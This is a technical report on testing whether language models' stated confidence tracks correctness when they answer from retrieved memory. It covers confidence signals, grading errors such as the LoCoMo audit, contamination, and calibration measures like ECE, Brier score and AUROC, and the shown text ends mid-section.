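# Does a Model's Stated Confidence Track Correctness When It Answers from Memory, and How to Test It

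## Answering from a store and stating confidence

A language model's parametric knowledge is what it can answer from its trained weights alone. That knowledge doesn't cover a company's internal rules, this morning's news or a user's appointments, so developers give the model a store, which is an external collection of documents, web pages or records of past conversations. When a question arrives, software searches the store and pastes a few items into the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from that text. The search step is called retrieval, and the whole process is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

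Many of these systems also ask the model how sure it is, and the model's stated confidence is the probability it gives in reply, in words or numbers. Stated confidence is useful only if it tracks correctness. Answers given with 80% confidence should be right about 80% of the time (calibration), and right answers should have higher confidence than wrong ones (discrimination).

Users need a stated confidence because they can't check every answer. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) points out that if the least confident answers are also the most likely to be wrong, a person can skip or override those and accept the rest. Software can also act on confidence automatically. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that use it to decide which outputs to ship, which to pass to a human and which to retry. In its tests on agent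 tasks, where the model carries out a series of actions, holding back the 10% of attempts with the lowest confidence raised the success rate of the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points. That confidence score drew on a log of the model's past successes and failures, though, so a stated number alone may not produce as large a gain.

### One question, from record to answer

For example, a personal assistant might keep notes on its user. On 21 September the user mentions a dentist appointment on Tuesday 13 October at 10:00, and the assistant records it. On 5 October the practice moves the appointment to Thursday 15 October at 15:30. The user mentions the change in passing, and the assistant writes a second record. Two days later the user asks, "When is my dentist appointment?" The system retrieves the three records that best match the question. The model reads them and answers "Thursday 15 October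 at 15:30", with a confidence of 90%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, write the second half of this sequence as a formula. A retriever R takes a question q and a corpus D and returns a handful of passages. The model f turns the question and the passages into an answer a and a confidence c:

(a, c) = f(q, R(q, D))

They also sort passages into four kinds, all of which could turn up in the dentist search. The 5 October record is a gold passage because it supports the correct answer. The 21 September record is counterfactual because it supports a wrong one. A note about the user's dental insurance would be relevant but wouldn't answer the question, and a shopping list would be irrelevant.

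The formula starts from a finished corpus. An assistant that writes its own store must first create the records, and any error it makes then carries through to its answers. It may never record the change of date, may record the wrong day, or may leave out that the appointment is for the user's daughter. In an illustrative example from Zhang and colleagues, an assistant orders groceries and adds the delivery to its owner's calendar but leaves out the delivery slot, so the date defaults to today. Every software call reports success, and the assistant states a confidence of 0.90. If someone later asks the assistant when the groceries are coming, it will answer from a false record.

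Retrieval can fail even when the store holds the right records. Suppose the October record reads "Dr Patel moved me to Thursday the 15th" and never mentions a dentist. A search for "dentist" may return only the September record. Errors can also occur in the last step, reading, when both records reach the prompt but the model answers from the older one or gets the time wrong.

When the model states its confidence, its context contains the instructions, the question, the retrieved records and the answer it has just written. This is enough information to detect a reading error. A retrieval error is detectable only when something is obviously missing, for instance when none of the records mentions an appointment. If the search returns only the September record, the result looks the same as a successful search. A writing error is also undetectable unless the bad record contradicts itself or another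 record in the context.

Suppose that writing succeeds 95% of the time, retrieval 90% of the time when writing has succeeded, and reading 98% of the time when both have. Ignoring lucky guesses, the whole system is right about 84% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98). A model that judged only its own reading would state 98%. It could still be calibrated if training or instructions led it to lower its stated confidence to allow for errors in writing and retrieval. Discrimination is harder. Suppose two users' assistants show the model the same sentence about Thursday, but one record is accurate and the other should say Tuesday. The model receives identical input in both cases, so it has no basis for stating lower confidence in the second.

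Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that a model's confidence should not be based only on its current attempt. Their method looks up 50 similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence, and counts how many succeeded. Such a log could reveal hidden failures in writing to a memory store or retrieving from it, if someone eventually checks the outcomes. None of their nine benchmarks tests recall from a memory store, so this is a guess.

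### The signals that people call confidence

A prompt for the dentist question might look like this:

> Record A, 21 September: Dentist, Tuesday 13 October, 10:00.
> Record B, 5 October: Dentist moved to Thursday 15 October, 15:30.
> Question: When is my dentist appointment?
> Write the shortest possible answer after "Answer:". On a new line, after "Confidence:", write the probability from 0 to 100 that this answer is correct.

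The number a model writes after "Confidence:" is a **stated number**. Getting one takes a single call to the model, and the method works with any model that can follow the format. Some models don't follow it, and *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) counts confidence that software cannot parse as a separate failure from a badly calibrated number.

To get **hedged wording** instead, the tester changes the last line of the prompt to ask for a phrase from a list. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", with a probability range beside each, such as 0.6 to 0.7 for "Likely". If the prompt gives no ranges, the tester has to assign a probability to each phrase. Tian and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. One used the probabilities that 123 survey respondents assigned to such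 phrases, and the other used the model's accuracy when it chose each phrase on a separate set of questions.

**Token probability** needs no request for confidence at all. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. Software reads off the probabilities of the tokens after "Answer:" and combines them, commonly as a geometric mean so that long answers don't score low merely for being long:

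score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 have a geometric mean of about 0.76. Calculating this requires access to the model's internals or an interface that exposes token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues note that most commercial interfaces to frontier models do not expose them.

Two variants read the probability of something other than the answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show the model its own proposed answer, ask whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and take the probability of "A". They call this P(True). *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) goes to the stated number itself. The model begins to write "0." and the software takes the probability P(d) of each possible next digit d, then averages over all ten:

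c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

If the model puts 70% probability on the digit 9 and 30% on the digit 5, the result is 0.83, whereas a single written reply would usually begin with 0.9.

To measure **agreement between repeated samples**, the tester drops the confidence line and sends the same prompt perhaps ten times, with the randomness setting high enough for answers to vary. Software groups the answers by meaning and scores the largest group by its share of the total. If eight of the ten answers are Thursday, the score is 0.8. This works without access to token probabilities but takes ten times as many model calls. It is particularly weak when retrieval from the store is incomplete. If retrieval supplied only the September record, all ten answers may be Tuesday, and that wrong answer would score 1.0.

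### From weather forecasts to chat models

The practice of grading stated probabilities comes from meteorology. Forecasters had argued for more than half a century over how to verify forecasts when *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) addressed probability forecasts. Its score, now called the Brier score, is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain is penalized 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry.

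In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic studied language models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Calibration was harder to achieve for P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own free-form answer being correct. This probability was typically near 50% with no worked examples in the prompt, but became reasonably calibrated with twenty. The team also tried training a model to write out its confidence as a percentage, such as 20% or 70%. Early trials showed no major gain, and the team switched to a trained add-on that outputs a probability directly.

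A year later, Tian and colleagues tried the plain request on chat models that companies had tuned on human feedback. Many of the models didn't expose token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from ten samples per question, which measures what this report calls agreement. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated numbers had a calibration error of 0.024, against 0.078 for the estimates. Across several models, stated numbers often cut the error by about half, though results for Claude 1 and Llama 2 were more mixed. The study didn't test the closed models' real token probabilities, and all of its models are now several generations old.

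### Why a result for one signal stays with that signal

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested whether these signals all roughly measure the same underlying quantity, so that a good result for one would be evidence for the rest. Tran measured four of them on the same conversations, in which a model answered a short trivia question and a scripted user then asked again, agreed, or challenged the answer and supplied either the right answer or a wrong one. The four signals were the model's stated confidence, the token probability of the answer, P(True), and the output of a probe, which is a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations. Tran trained the probe to predict correctness on first answers and then left it unchanged.

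The table gives the average change in each signal after the user's message for the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions. Just under 60% of its first answers were right.

| | User asks again | User supplies the right answer | User supplies a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Token probability | +0.14 | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| Probe | +0.15 | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| P(True) | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.26 |
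| Accuracy afterwards | 57% | 84.5% | 44.5% |

In the middle column, the model was much more accurate, but its stated confidence fell. P(True) hardly changed except when the user pushed for a wrong answer.

Tran concludes that the signals cannot all be estimates of a single belief, though several poor measures of one belief could also disagree. Either way, the choice of signal matters in practice. For 195 of these questions, Tran also computed AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance level. On first answers, token probability and P(True) both scored 0.852, and the stated number scored 0.564. A developer who validated token probability on this model and then showed users the stated percentage would have given them a number that did little better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.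 After the user had pushed a wrong answer, the stated number scored higher than token probability, at 0.729 to 0.630.

The evidence has limits. Tran found this pattern afterwards; of the two hypotheses he registered in advance, one failed and the other was inconclusive. The models are small and open, and the answers are short. The exact pattern is specific to Qwen2.5-7B. Phi-4, another open model, raised its stated confidence after all four kinds of message. But the disagreement between the signals, which is what matters here, did recur in the other models he checked.

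The way models produce the number may be part of the explanation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that intervening on a model's internal state just before the answer, the state that yields the first answer token, did not affect the confidence it then stated, but intervening on the state just after the answer did. That suggests stated confidence comes from a second, separate assessment of how well the answer fits the question. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, average stated confidence was 25 to 60 points above token probability on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. Tran's Qwen model was underconfident, stating 0.28 on average when 59% of its answers were right.

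The token probability a model assigns to an answer can change with the text placed before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four datasets, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the preceding text. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of answers also changed, and in 8 of the 20 model-dataset combinations, so did which measure, token probability or stated confidence, better separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

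Tran did not test hedged wording or agreement between samples. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tests both in five Qwen2.5 models of at most 7 billion parameters. On 842 questions, hedged wording converted to probabilities had a smaller calibration error than agreement between samples, which fits the 2023 result for stated confidence. This was largely because those probabilities stayed close to the model's average accuracy, and agreement separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well.

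Ghosh and colleagues also asked for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five phrases, and a choice between answering and passing. They had set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating the formats as one measure. The correlations were 0.13 between the number and the phrases, 0.25 between the phrases and the choice, and −0.07 between the number and the choice. In the choice format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero, so answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. The models gave a number of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, and they passed in 26.8% of those cases.

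## What counts as a correct answer

Before measuring calibration, a tester has to decide which answers count as correct. When a model answers from a memory store, the tester can require an answer to be true, meaning that it matches the world, or supported, meaning that the store contains an adequate basis for it. Many answers meet both standards or neither, but an answer can meet just one.

### Truth and support

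The assistant in the dentist example could give all four kinds of answer:

| | The store supports it | The store doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| True | "Your appointment is on Thursday 15 October." The latest record gives that date, and so does the practice's diary. | "The clocks go back on 25 October." No record mentions the clocks, and the model supplied the date from parametric knowledge. |
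| False | "Your appointment is on Thursday 15 October." The practice has since moved it to Friday, and the user never told the assistant. | "The check-up will cost £40." No record mentions a price, and the practice charges £65. |

The two answers in the left column are identical, and the model read the same record to produce them. The record supports both answers, but the second is false because the store is wrong, so it counts as a mistake only when judged by truth. Truth is what matters to a user who wants to turn up on the right day, but support is more informative for a developer who wants to know whether the model reads its records properly.

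The same stated confidence can therefore be well calibrated by one standard and badly calibrated by the other. Suppose two assistants each answer 100 questions and state 90% confidence every time. One answers general questions from an encyclopedia with many gaps, which it often fills from memory. The other answers from personal notes, many of which are outdated.

| | True, supported | True, unsupported | False, supported | False, unsupported | Total true | Total supported |
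|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia assistant | 57 | 33 | 3 | 7 | 90 | 60 |
| Personal assistant | 57 | 3 | 33 | 7 | 60 | 90 |

The encyclopedia assistant is perfectly calibrated when its answers are graded for truth, but 30 points overconfident when they are graded for support. These two results are swapped for the personal assistant.

The request for confidence should therefore make clear whether the tester means truth or support. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, ask for the probability that an answer is fully correct "with no material factual error", which is a question about truth. A tester interested in support would ask how likely it is that the records support the answer. For the dentist appointment, a model could reasonably give 99% for support and 90% for truth, because people sometimes forget to mention changes.

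### When retrieval finds nothing useful

The choice of standard matters most when the search returns nothing that answers the question. Researchers disagree about what the model should do then.

Liu and colleagues want it to fall back on parametric knowledge. Under their "Parametric Fallback" rule, a model that receives no gold passage should disregard the passages it did receive. Its answer and confidence should be about the same as if it had received none:

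f(q, P) ≈ f(q, ∅) when P contains no gold passage

They apply the same rule when a counterfactual passage appears, reasoning that the model cannot reliably determine which passage is factually correct. The model has to work out for itself which passages are gold before it can follow the rule, and they train models to do this.

The argument for falling back on memory is that refusing loses correct answers. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) measured how many on a set of trivia questions. With no passages, the model answered 83.7% correctly. When it was told to answer only from the context and given three true but off-topic passages, it got 0 out of 147, declining every time. Ordinary retrieval also lowered its accuracy by about six points compared with no retrieval, because the search failed to find the answer to some questions. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model answered the San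 Francisco 49ers without context and "Not enough information" with it. The no-passage runs had to use a different instruction, so the comparison shows how many correct answers the "only from context" rule loses, but it is little evidence of how off-topic passages would affect the model without that rule.

The argument for refusing to answer from memory is that nobody can check such an answer against a record, and it may be out of date. For private matters, the weights contain nothing relevant, so if a search for a dentist appointment finds nothing, any date the model gives is a guess. Company rules are riskier because general knowledge supplies a plausible answer. If an employee asks how long staff have to file expenses, the model may answer "30 days" because that is common, when the company's own policy allows 14. The employee can't tell that the figure didn't come from the policy.

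Falling back on memory suits general trivia, where the model often knows the answer and the answer is the same for everyone, but refusing is better for facts about a user's life. In principle, a model could still give a date for the user's dentist appointment and state a confidence of 2%. That confidence might be perfectly calibrated, but a date with a 2% chance of being right is no use to the patient, and a calendar program that reads only the answer would still enter it.

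Many systems get both kinds of question. For these, *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) takes an intermediate position, that a model should refuse only when the retrieved documents and its weights together can't support an answer. The paper warns against instructing the model to use only the documents. Given a context-only prompt from another benchmark, models refused many of the paper's questions that they could have answered.

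The questions are about the video game Minecraft, and the retrieval store is a copy of its wiki from 31 March 2025. One question is how many armor points a horse gets from copper horse armor. The correct answer is 4, but the wiki first documented the item in July 2025, and the retrieved pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B, in its thinking mode, replied that copper horse armor isn't a recognized item and so gives 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, tested without retrieval, replied that it gives 8 points.

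Thakur and colleagues accept only the first reply. They call the second a premise denial, meaning that the model rejects something in the question that it can't check, and they would mark it as a failure even if the denial was correct. They also count lucky guesses as failures. For example, some questions ask whether new copper tools accept an enchantment that iron tools accept. A model could guess that the rule for iron also applies to copper and often be right, but neither the store nor its training establishes this, so they want it to refuse.

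Under this standard, an answer must be supported, and the model's weights count as a second source of support. This can conflict with calibration for truth. A model that guessed "yes" to such questions with 80% confidence and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, even though it should have refused to answer. The standard is also harder to apply than either of the simpler rules, because the tester needs to know what is in the weights.

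### How graders make mistakes

Testers have to apply their chosen standard to hundreds or thousands of answers, so they usually have a program compare each one with a list of reference answers. In practice, "correct" means "matches the list", which is only a stand-in for truth or support.

The simplest method, exact match, requires the whole answer to equal a reference, ignoring differences in capitals and punctuation. Stanford AI Lab's *fantastic bugs* describes a grader that accepts only "4" and so marks "$4.00" wrong. A looser method, used by Liu and colleagues, requires only that the answer contain a reference. If the reference is "Thursday 15 October", this method correctly accepts "Thursday 15 October at 15:30", but it also accepts "either Tuesday 13 or Thursday 15 October", which doesn't settle on one date.

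Feng and colleagues counted both kinds of mistake on 141 short answers, of which human annotators had judged 115 correct and 26 wrong. Exact match rejected 48 of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. The looser method rejected 19 correct answers and accepted 2 wrong ones. Accuracy is therefore 82% by human judgment, 70% by the looser method and 48% by exact match. A model that stated 82% confidence in every answer would appear calibrated by human judgment but 34 points overconfident by exact match.

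Some of those errors came from the references, which can be incomplete or partly wrong, and no method of comparing text can fix that. For example, one question asked for both the source and the end of a river, but its reference gave only the end.

Many testers now use a model judge, a second language model that grades the answer using the question and the references. A judge can recognize a paraphrase, but if it is given only the references, it will tend to reject correct answers that they leave out. Feng and colleagues looked at 26 answers that a public dataset had marked incorrect but their own annotators found factually correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges given only the references scored these answers 0.29 to 0.34 on average. Judges also given facts retrieved for the question scored them 0.65 to 0.78.

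Letting a judge reply "cannot judge" can also skew the measured accuracy. In four judges that the same team built earlier, 79% to 89% of the answers given this verdict were correct. A tester who leaves these answers out of the count makes the model look less accurate than it is.

### The LoCoMo audit

Grading on a single benchmark can both reject correct answers and accept wrong ones, as with LoCoMo. This benchmark, widely cited in research on memory for AI assistants, tests whether a system can answer questions about long conversations. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) checked its reference answers against the conversations and found 99 of 1,540 wrong (6.4%).

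In one case, a speaker refers to "this beauty", and the caption of the attached picture reads "a red sports car". The reference answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", a name that appears only in the search text an annotator used to find the picture. Memory systems don't receive that text, so nothing in the store supports the answer, even if it is true, and a system that correctly replies "a red sports car" is marked wrong. In another case, a speaker says "last Saturday" on a Thursday, and the reference gives the date of the Sunday. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. Because of errors like these, a system that answered every question correctly and stated 100% confidence each time would score about 93.6% and appear 6.4 points overconfident.

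Penfield Labs also tested the benchmark's judge, a small OpenAI model called gpt-4o-mini. They wrote a deliberately wrong but on-topic answer to each of the 1,540 questions and graded these answers with the prompts and settings that published evaluations use. The judge accepted 62.81% of them. It caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted vague answers that identified the right topic and missed every detail. A system tends to produce such vague answers when it retrieves the right conversation but the model extracts nothing from it.

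Spencer (2026) notes in *Ground Truth First* that the audit hasn't been peer reviewed, but that its materials are public and reproducible and an open issue on the benchmark's own repository corroborates it. The 62.81% rate is for answers written to fool the judge. In a normal evaluation, the number of wrong answers the judge accepts depends on how many of them are vague.

### How a lenient grader hides overconfidence

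Suppose a memory assistant answers 100 questions and states 90% confidence each time. It gets 60 right and gives vague, wrong answers to the other 40, so it is 30 points overconfident. If a judge accepts all 60 correct answers, and accepts vague wrong ones at the rate Penfield Labs found, it also accepts 25 of the 40 wrong answers. Measured accuracy is then 85%, and the assistant looks only 5 points overconfident. Its Brier score improves from 0.33 to 0.13, although its answers are the same.

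The general formula is short. If a is the true accuracy, m is the share of correct answers that the grader rejects and l is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

measured accuracy = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × l

A lenient grader marks many wrong answers as correct (a high l), which raises measured accuracy and hides overconfidence. A strict grader marks many correct answers as wrong (a high m), which lowers measured accuracy and makes a well-calibrated model look overconfident.

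Lenient grading can also lower the scores of a model whose confidence is accurate. Suppose an assistant states 90% confidence on 50 specific answers and gets 45 right, and states 20% on 50 vague answers and gets 10 right. It is perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.85. Now suppose the judge catches all five specific errors but again accepts 25 of the 40 vague wrong answers. The vague group appears to be 70% correct, so the assistant looks badly underconfident on those answers, and its AUROC falls to 0.66. A developer relying on these figures might train the assistant to be more confident in its vague answers, which would make its calibration worse.

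### When the grader picks the confidence method

Developers often use graded answers to choose between methods for producing a confidence figure. Feng and colleagues tested whether a faulty grader can lead developers to choose the wrong method.

The test started with 300 questions, 100 each from three public datasets (NQ-open, TriviaQA and HotpotQA), but 55 had already been used in development and were set aside. Two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed version of Qwen3-8B, answered each question and then stated the probability that the answer was correct. The candidate confidence estimates included this raw number, a constant, and recalibrated versions of the raw number. Recalibration uses past results to convert each stated number into a new one. One version, Platt scaling, fits a smooth S-shaped curve, and another, isotonic regression, fits a step-shaped curve that never goes down.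 For Qwen, the candidates also included token probability and its recalibrated versions.

The team graded answers by exact match and fitted the recalibration on 107 questions. They used another 48 to pick the method with the lowest Brier score for each model and dataset. The selected method was always a recalibrated version or the constant. They kept 90 questions for the test and had people grade the resulting 180 answers only after settling every choice. The annotators judged 141 of these correct or incorrect, and nearly all the rest were refusals.

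The chosen methods beat the raw number by 0.239 Brier points when answers were graded by exact match. When people graded the same answers, with the same confidence figures, the chosen methods were worse by 0.103 points (0.220 against 0.117, 95% interval 0.033 to 0.166). In a system that accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 80%, switching from the raw number to the chosen methods would reject 57.4 more correct answers per 100 and only 7.8 more wrong ones.

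A single answer from the study shows how this happens. The answer was correct, but exact match marked it wrong. The raw confidence was 1.00 and the isotonic version gave 0.72. Under the human label, the raw number has a penalty of 0 and the isotonic version a penalty of 0.078. Under exact match the penalties are 1 and 0.518, so the less confident method wins. Feng and colleagues derive the total effect for any two methods a and b:

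shift = −2 × average of (pₐ − p_b) × (s − y)

Here pₐ and p_b are the two methods' confidence figures for an answer, s is the grader's score and y is the human verdict. A negative shift favors method a. With the isotonic version as method a, the shift for this answer is −2 × (0.72 − 1.00) × (0 − 1) = −0.56. Grading errors have no effect when the two methods give the same confidence. Exact match's only errors were rejections of correct answers, so each one favored whichever method was less confident.

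The formula is algebra and holds for any grader, but the size of the effect is much less certain. When the team repeated the study on 255 new questions, human judgment still favored the raw number, but by only 0.017, and the interval included zero. The questions were also general knowledge, and only those from HotpotQA came with passages. Model judges did better than exact match on the first set, where, with the answers pooled, their grades all favored the same method as the humans' grades. On the new questions, the grades from the three judges given only references all favored a recalibrated method, though choosing it would worsen the Brier score by less than 0.02.

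The team proposes a grader called FactForm, which accepts an answer that matches a reference and otherwise checks it against facts from Wikipedia. On new answers, its error, averaged equally over correct and incorrect answers, was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight conventional graders. But Wikipedia doesn't cover private facts such as a dentist appointment. And on answers already marked correct using the dataset's own references, a plain judge making a yes-or-no decision had an error of 0.192, compared with 0.244 for FactForm. For a private store, a tester would probably do better to compile a complete list of references.

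### Questions the model can answer without the store

Even with perfect grading, a test is not valid if the model can answer its questions without the memory store. If the facts behind a benchmark were in the model's training data, the model may answer from its weights, and the result then measures its parametric knowledge. Researchers call this contamination.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 80% of a set of trivia questions and states 80% confidence on each. It looks well calibrated with or without the retrieval store. A developer then uses it to answer questions about a user's personal notes, where its weights don't help and retrieval and reading succeed half the time. If the model still states 80%, it is 30 points overconfident, and the trivia results didn't show this. The model in *In RAG We Trust?* scored 83.7% with no passages. That is a good argument for falling back on parametric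 knowledge, but it also makes those questions a poor test of whether a model's confidence depends on what it retrieved.

Spencer cites a figure of 70% to 85% for the share of memory-benchmark questions that models can answer from pretraining alone. The figure comes from *MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and applies to only one of its five sets of tasks, which consists of research questions built from Wikipedia and academic search engines. That material might well have been in the models' training data, unlike a user's appointments.

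Xu and colleagues dealt with the problem by disguising the facts. A language model picked out the names, organizations, numbers and years and invented substitutes, which a program then swapped in consistently throughout the questions, answers and documents. The main text reports that scores without memory then fell to nearly zero, and that memory added 0.85 to 0.95. According to the appendix, the 0.70 to 0.85 comes from a pilot, and after the substitutions and some other fixes the score was 0.113 without memory and 0.808 with it, a smaller gain of about 0.69. Contamination was clearly severe in the pilot, but the substitutions may not account for the whole drop, because several things changed at once.

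An easier check is to ask every question once with the store disconnected and report separately the questions the model gets right. Thakur and colleagues do this for their unanswerable questions. They chose facts documented only after the store's cut-off date, but a fact missing from the store may still be in the model's weights. Spencer avoids the problem by scripting a fictional user's life before generating any text about it. The script determines what is true, and a second check confirms that the finished text supports the answer, so a tester can grade truth and support separately.

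A model has no memory of invented facts, so testing with them can't show whether it correctly relies on its memory when a search result is unhelpful. That test requires real facts, some that the model can recall and some that it can't, and a record of which are which.

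## Measuring whether confidence tracks correctness

After grading, a tester has a stated confidence c, between 0 and 1, and a grade y, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, for each answer. Several measures summarize these numbers, and they can rank two systems differently. Suppose two systems answer the same 100 questions and each gets 60 right. System A states 60% confidence every time. System B states 99% on its 60 right answers and 90% on its 40 wrong ones.

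| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 60% | 95.4% |
| ECE, ten equal bins | 0 | 0.354 |
| Brier score | 0.240 | 0.324 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Average confidence on wrong answers | 60% | 90% |

System A does better than System B on every measure except AUROC. But anyone who knows that B says 90% only when it is wrong can use its stated confidence to separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly, which is impossible with A.

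### Expected calibration error

To calculate ECE, software groups the answers into bins by stated confidence. With ten equal bins, confidences from 0 to 10% go in one bin, 10 to 20% in the next, and so on. If bin k holds nₖ of the N answers, with average confidence cₖ and accuracy aₖ, then

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence differs from accuracy by an average of 10 percentage points across the bins. All of A's answers share a bin in which confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so its ECE is 0. All of B's answers fall in the top bin, where confidence averages 95.4% and accuracy is 60%.

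System A's perfect score reflects a known weakness of ECE. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* notes that a constant confidence equal to overall accuracy always has zero ECE. A developer who tuned a system for ECE alone could end up with one like System A.

ECE also hides the direction of the error. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a signed gap:

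overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

This is +35.4 points for System B. The signed gap has the opposite weakness, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. The models in that paper became more overconfident as questions got harder but were underconfident on two easier sets, so a gap averaged over all the questions would understate the errors on both kinds.

The two figures are more informative together. When a user pushed a wrong answer on Qwen2.5-7B, Tran found that the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.50 to 0.38, even though average confidence went from 31 points below accuracy to 34 points below. These figures imply that bins with too little confidence contributed about 0.41 to the ECE before the push and 0.36 after it, while bins with too much contributed about 0.10 and then 0.02. The model had lowered its confidence almost everywhere, which removed most of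 its overconfidence but left it about as underconfident on average.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

System A is off by 0.4 on each right answer and 0.6 on each wrong one, so its score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. System B is off by 0.01 on each right answer and 0.90 on each wrong one, so its score is 0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.81, or about 0.324.

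Statisticians call this a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that the only way to get the best expected score is to state the true probability. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states c, the expected penalty is

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when c equals p. ECE lacks this property, and *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats the standard criticism that trivial predictors can minimize it.

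A single Brier score doesn't reveal whether a system has poor calibration or poor discrimination. In 1973 Allan Murphy published a way to separate them. Group the answers by stated confidence as before, and let a be overall accuracy. Then

Brier = Σ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term, reliability, is a squared version of calibration error, and lower is better. The second, resolution, is how much accuracy differs between groups, and higher is better. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the share of answers that are right.

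| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| System B | 0.324 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.324 |

Resolution can't exceed uncertainty, so B has the highest resolution possible. Its whole Brier score is calibration error.

The equation is exact only if every answer in a group has the same stated confidence. Ten equal-width bins would put B's 90% and 99% answers together, so B's measured resolution would be zero even though it discriminates perfectly. Resolution also ignores direction, so a system that was right more often at low confidence than at high would still score well, although its AUROC would be below 0.5.

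In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, hedged wording had better calibration, but agreement between samples had better discrimination. The decomposition shows which difference affected the Brier score more. Agreement was better on resolution (0.064 against 0.032) by about five times as much as it was worse on reliability (0.008 against 0.002), so it had the lower, and therefore better, Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

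### AUROC and the coverage curve

To compute AUROC, take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer. If c⁺ is the confidence of the right answer and c⁻ that of the wrong one, then

AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ × P(c⁺ = c⁻)

The 100 answers contain 60 × 40 = 2,400 such pairs. In every pair, System B gives the right answer more confidence, while System A gives both answers the same confidence. Liu and colleagues print the formula without the second term. Read literally, their version would give System A a score of 0 instead of 0.5.

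AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If B had stated 2% on right answers and 1% on wrong ones, its AUROC would still be 1.0. A model can therefore have a better AUROC but a worse ECE on one dataset than on another, as happened when Liu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B passages found by keyword search. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, its ECE was 0.205 and its AUROC was 0.485, slightly worse than chance. On Natural Questions, its ECE was much worse at 0.369, but its AUROC was 0.688. Guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, which probably kept accuracy closer to the model's high confidence on StrategyQA.

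A high AUROC doesn't prove that a model has judged its own work. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested GPT-5.1 on simulated household tasks and multiplied together its stated confidence at each step. One version of this score had an AUROC of 0.962 and an ECE of 0.441. When Matsnev replaced the stated confidences with random numbers, the AUROC was still 0.944, and using 1 divided by the number of steps gave 0.976. Long attempts tended to fail, and multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller product, so the score mostly reflected length. For an assistant that answers from memory, a tester can similarly check whether the length of the answer or the type of question predicts errors as well as stated confidence does.

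AUROC averages over all pairs, but a developer usually has to choose one cutoff. For a cutoff t,

coverage(t) = share of answers with c ≥ t

selective accuracy(t) = accuracy among the answers with c ≥ t

Plotting selective accuracy against coverage for every t shows what each cutoff would achieve. For System B, a cutoff of 95% gives 60% coverage and 100% accuracy. Covering 80% of the questions would mean adding 20 of the wrong answers, picked at random, and accuracy would fall to 75%. System A offers no real choice. Any cutoff keeps all its answers or none, and a random selection from them would be about 60% right at any coverage. (A model that refuses on its own account complicates these counts, which the section on refusal takes up.)

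### What a correlation coefficient adds

Some testers report the ordinary correlation between confidence and correctness. With grades of 0 and 1, it can be written as

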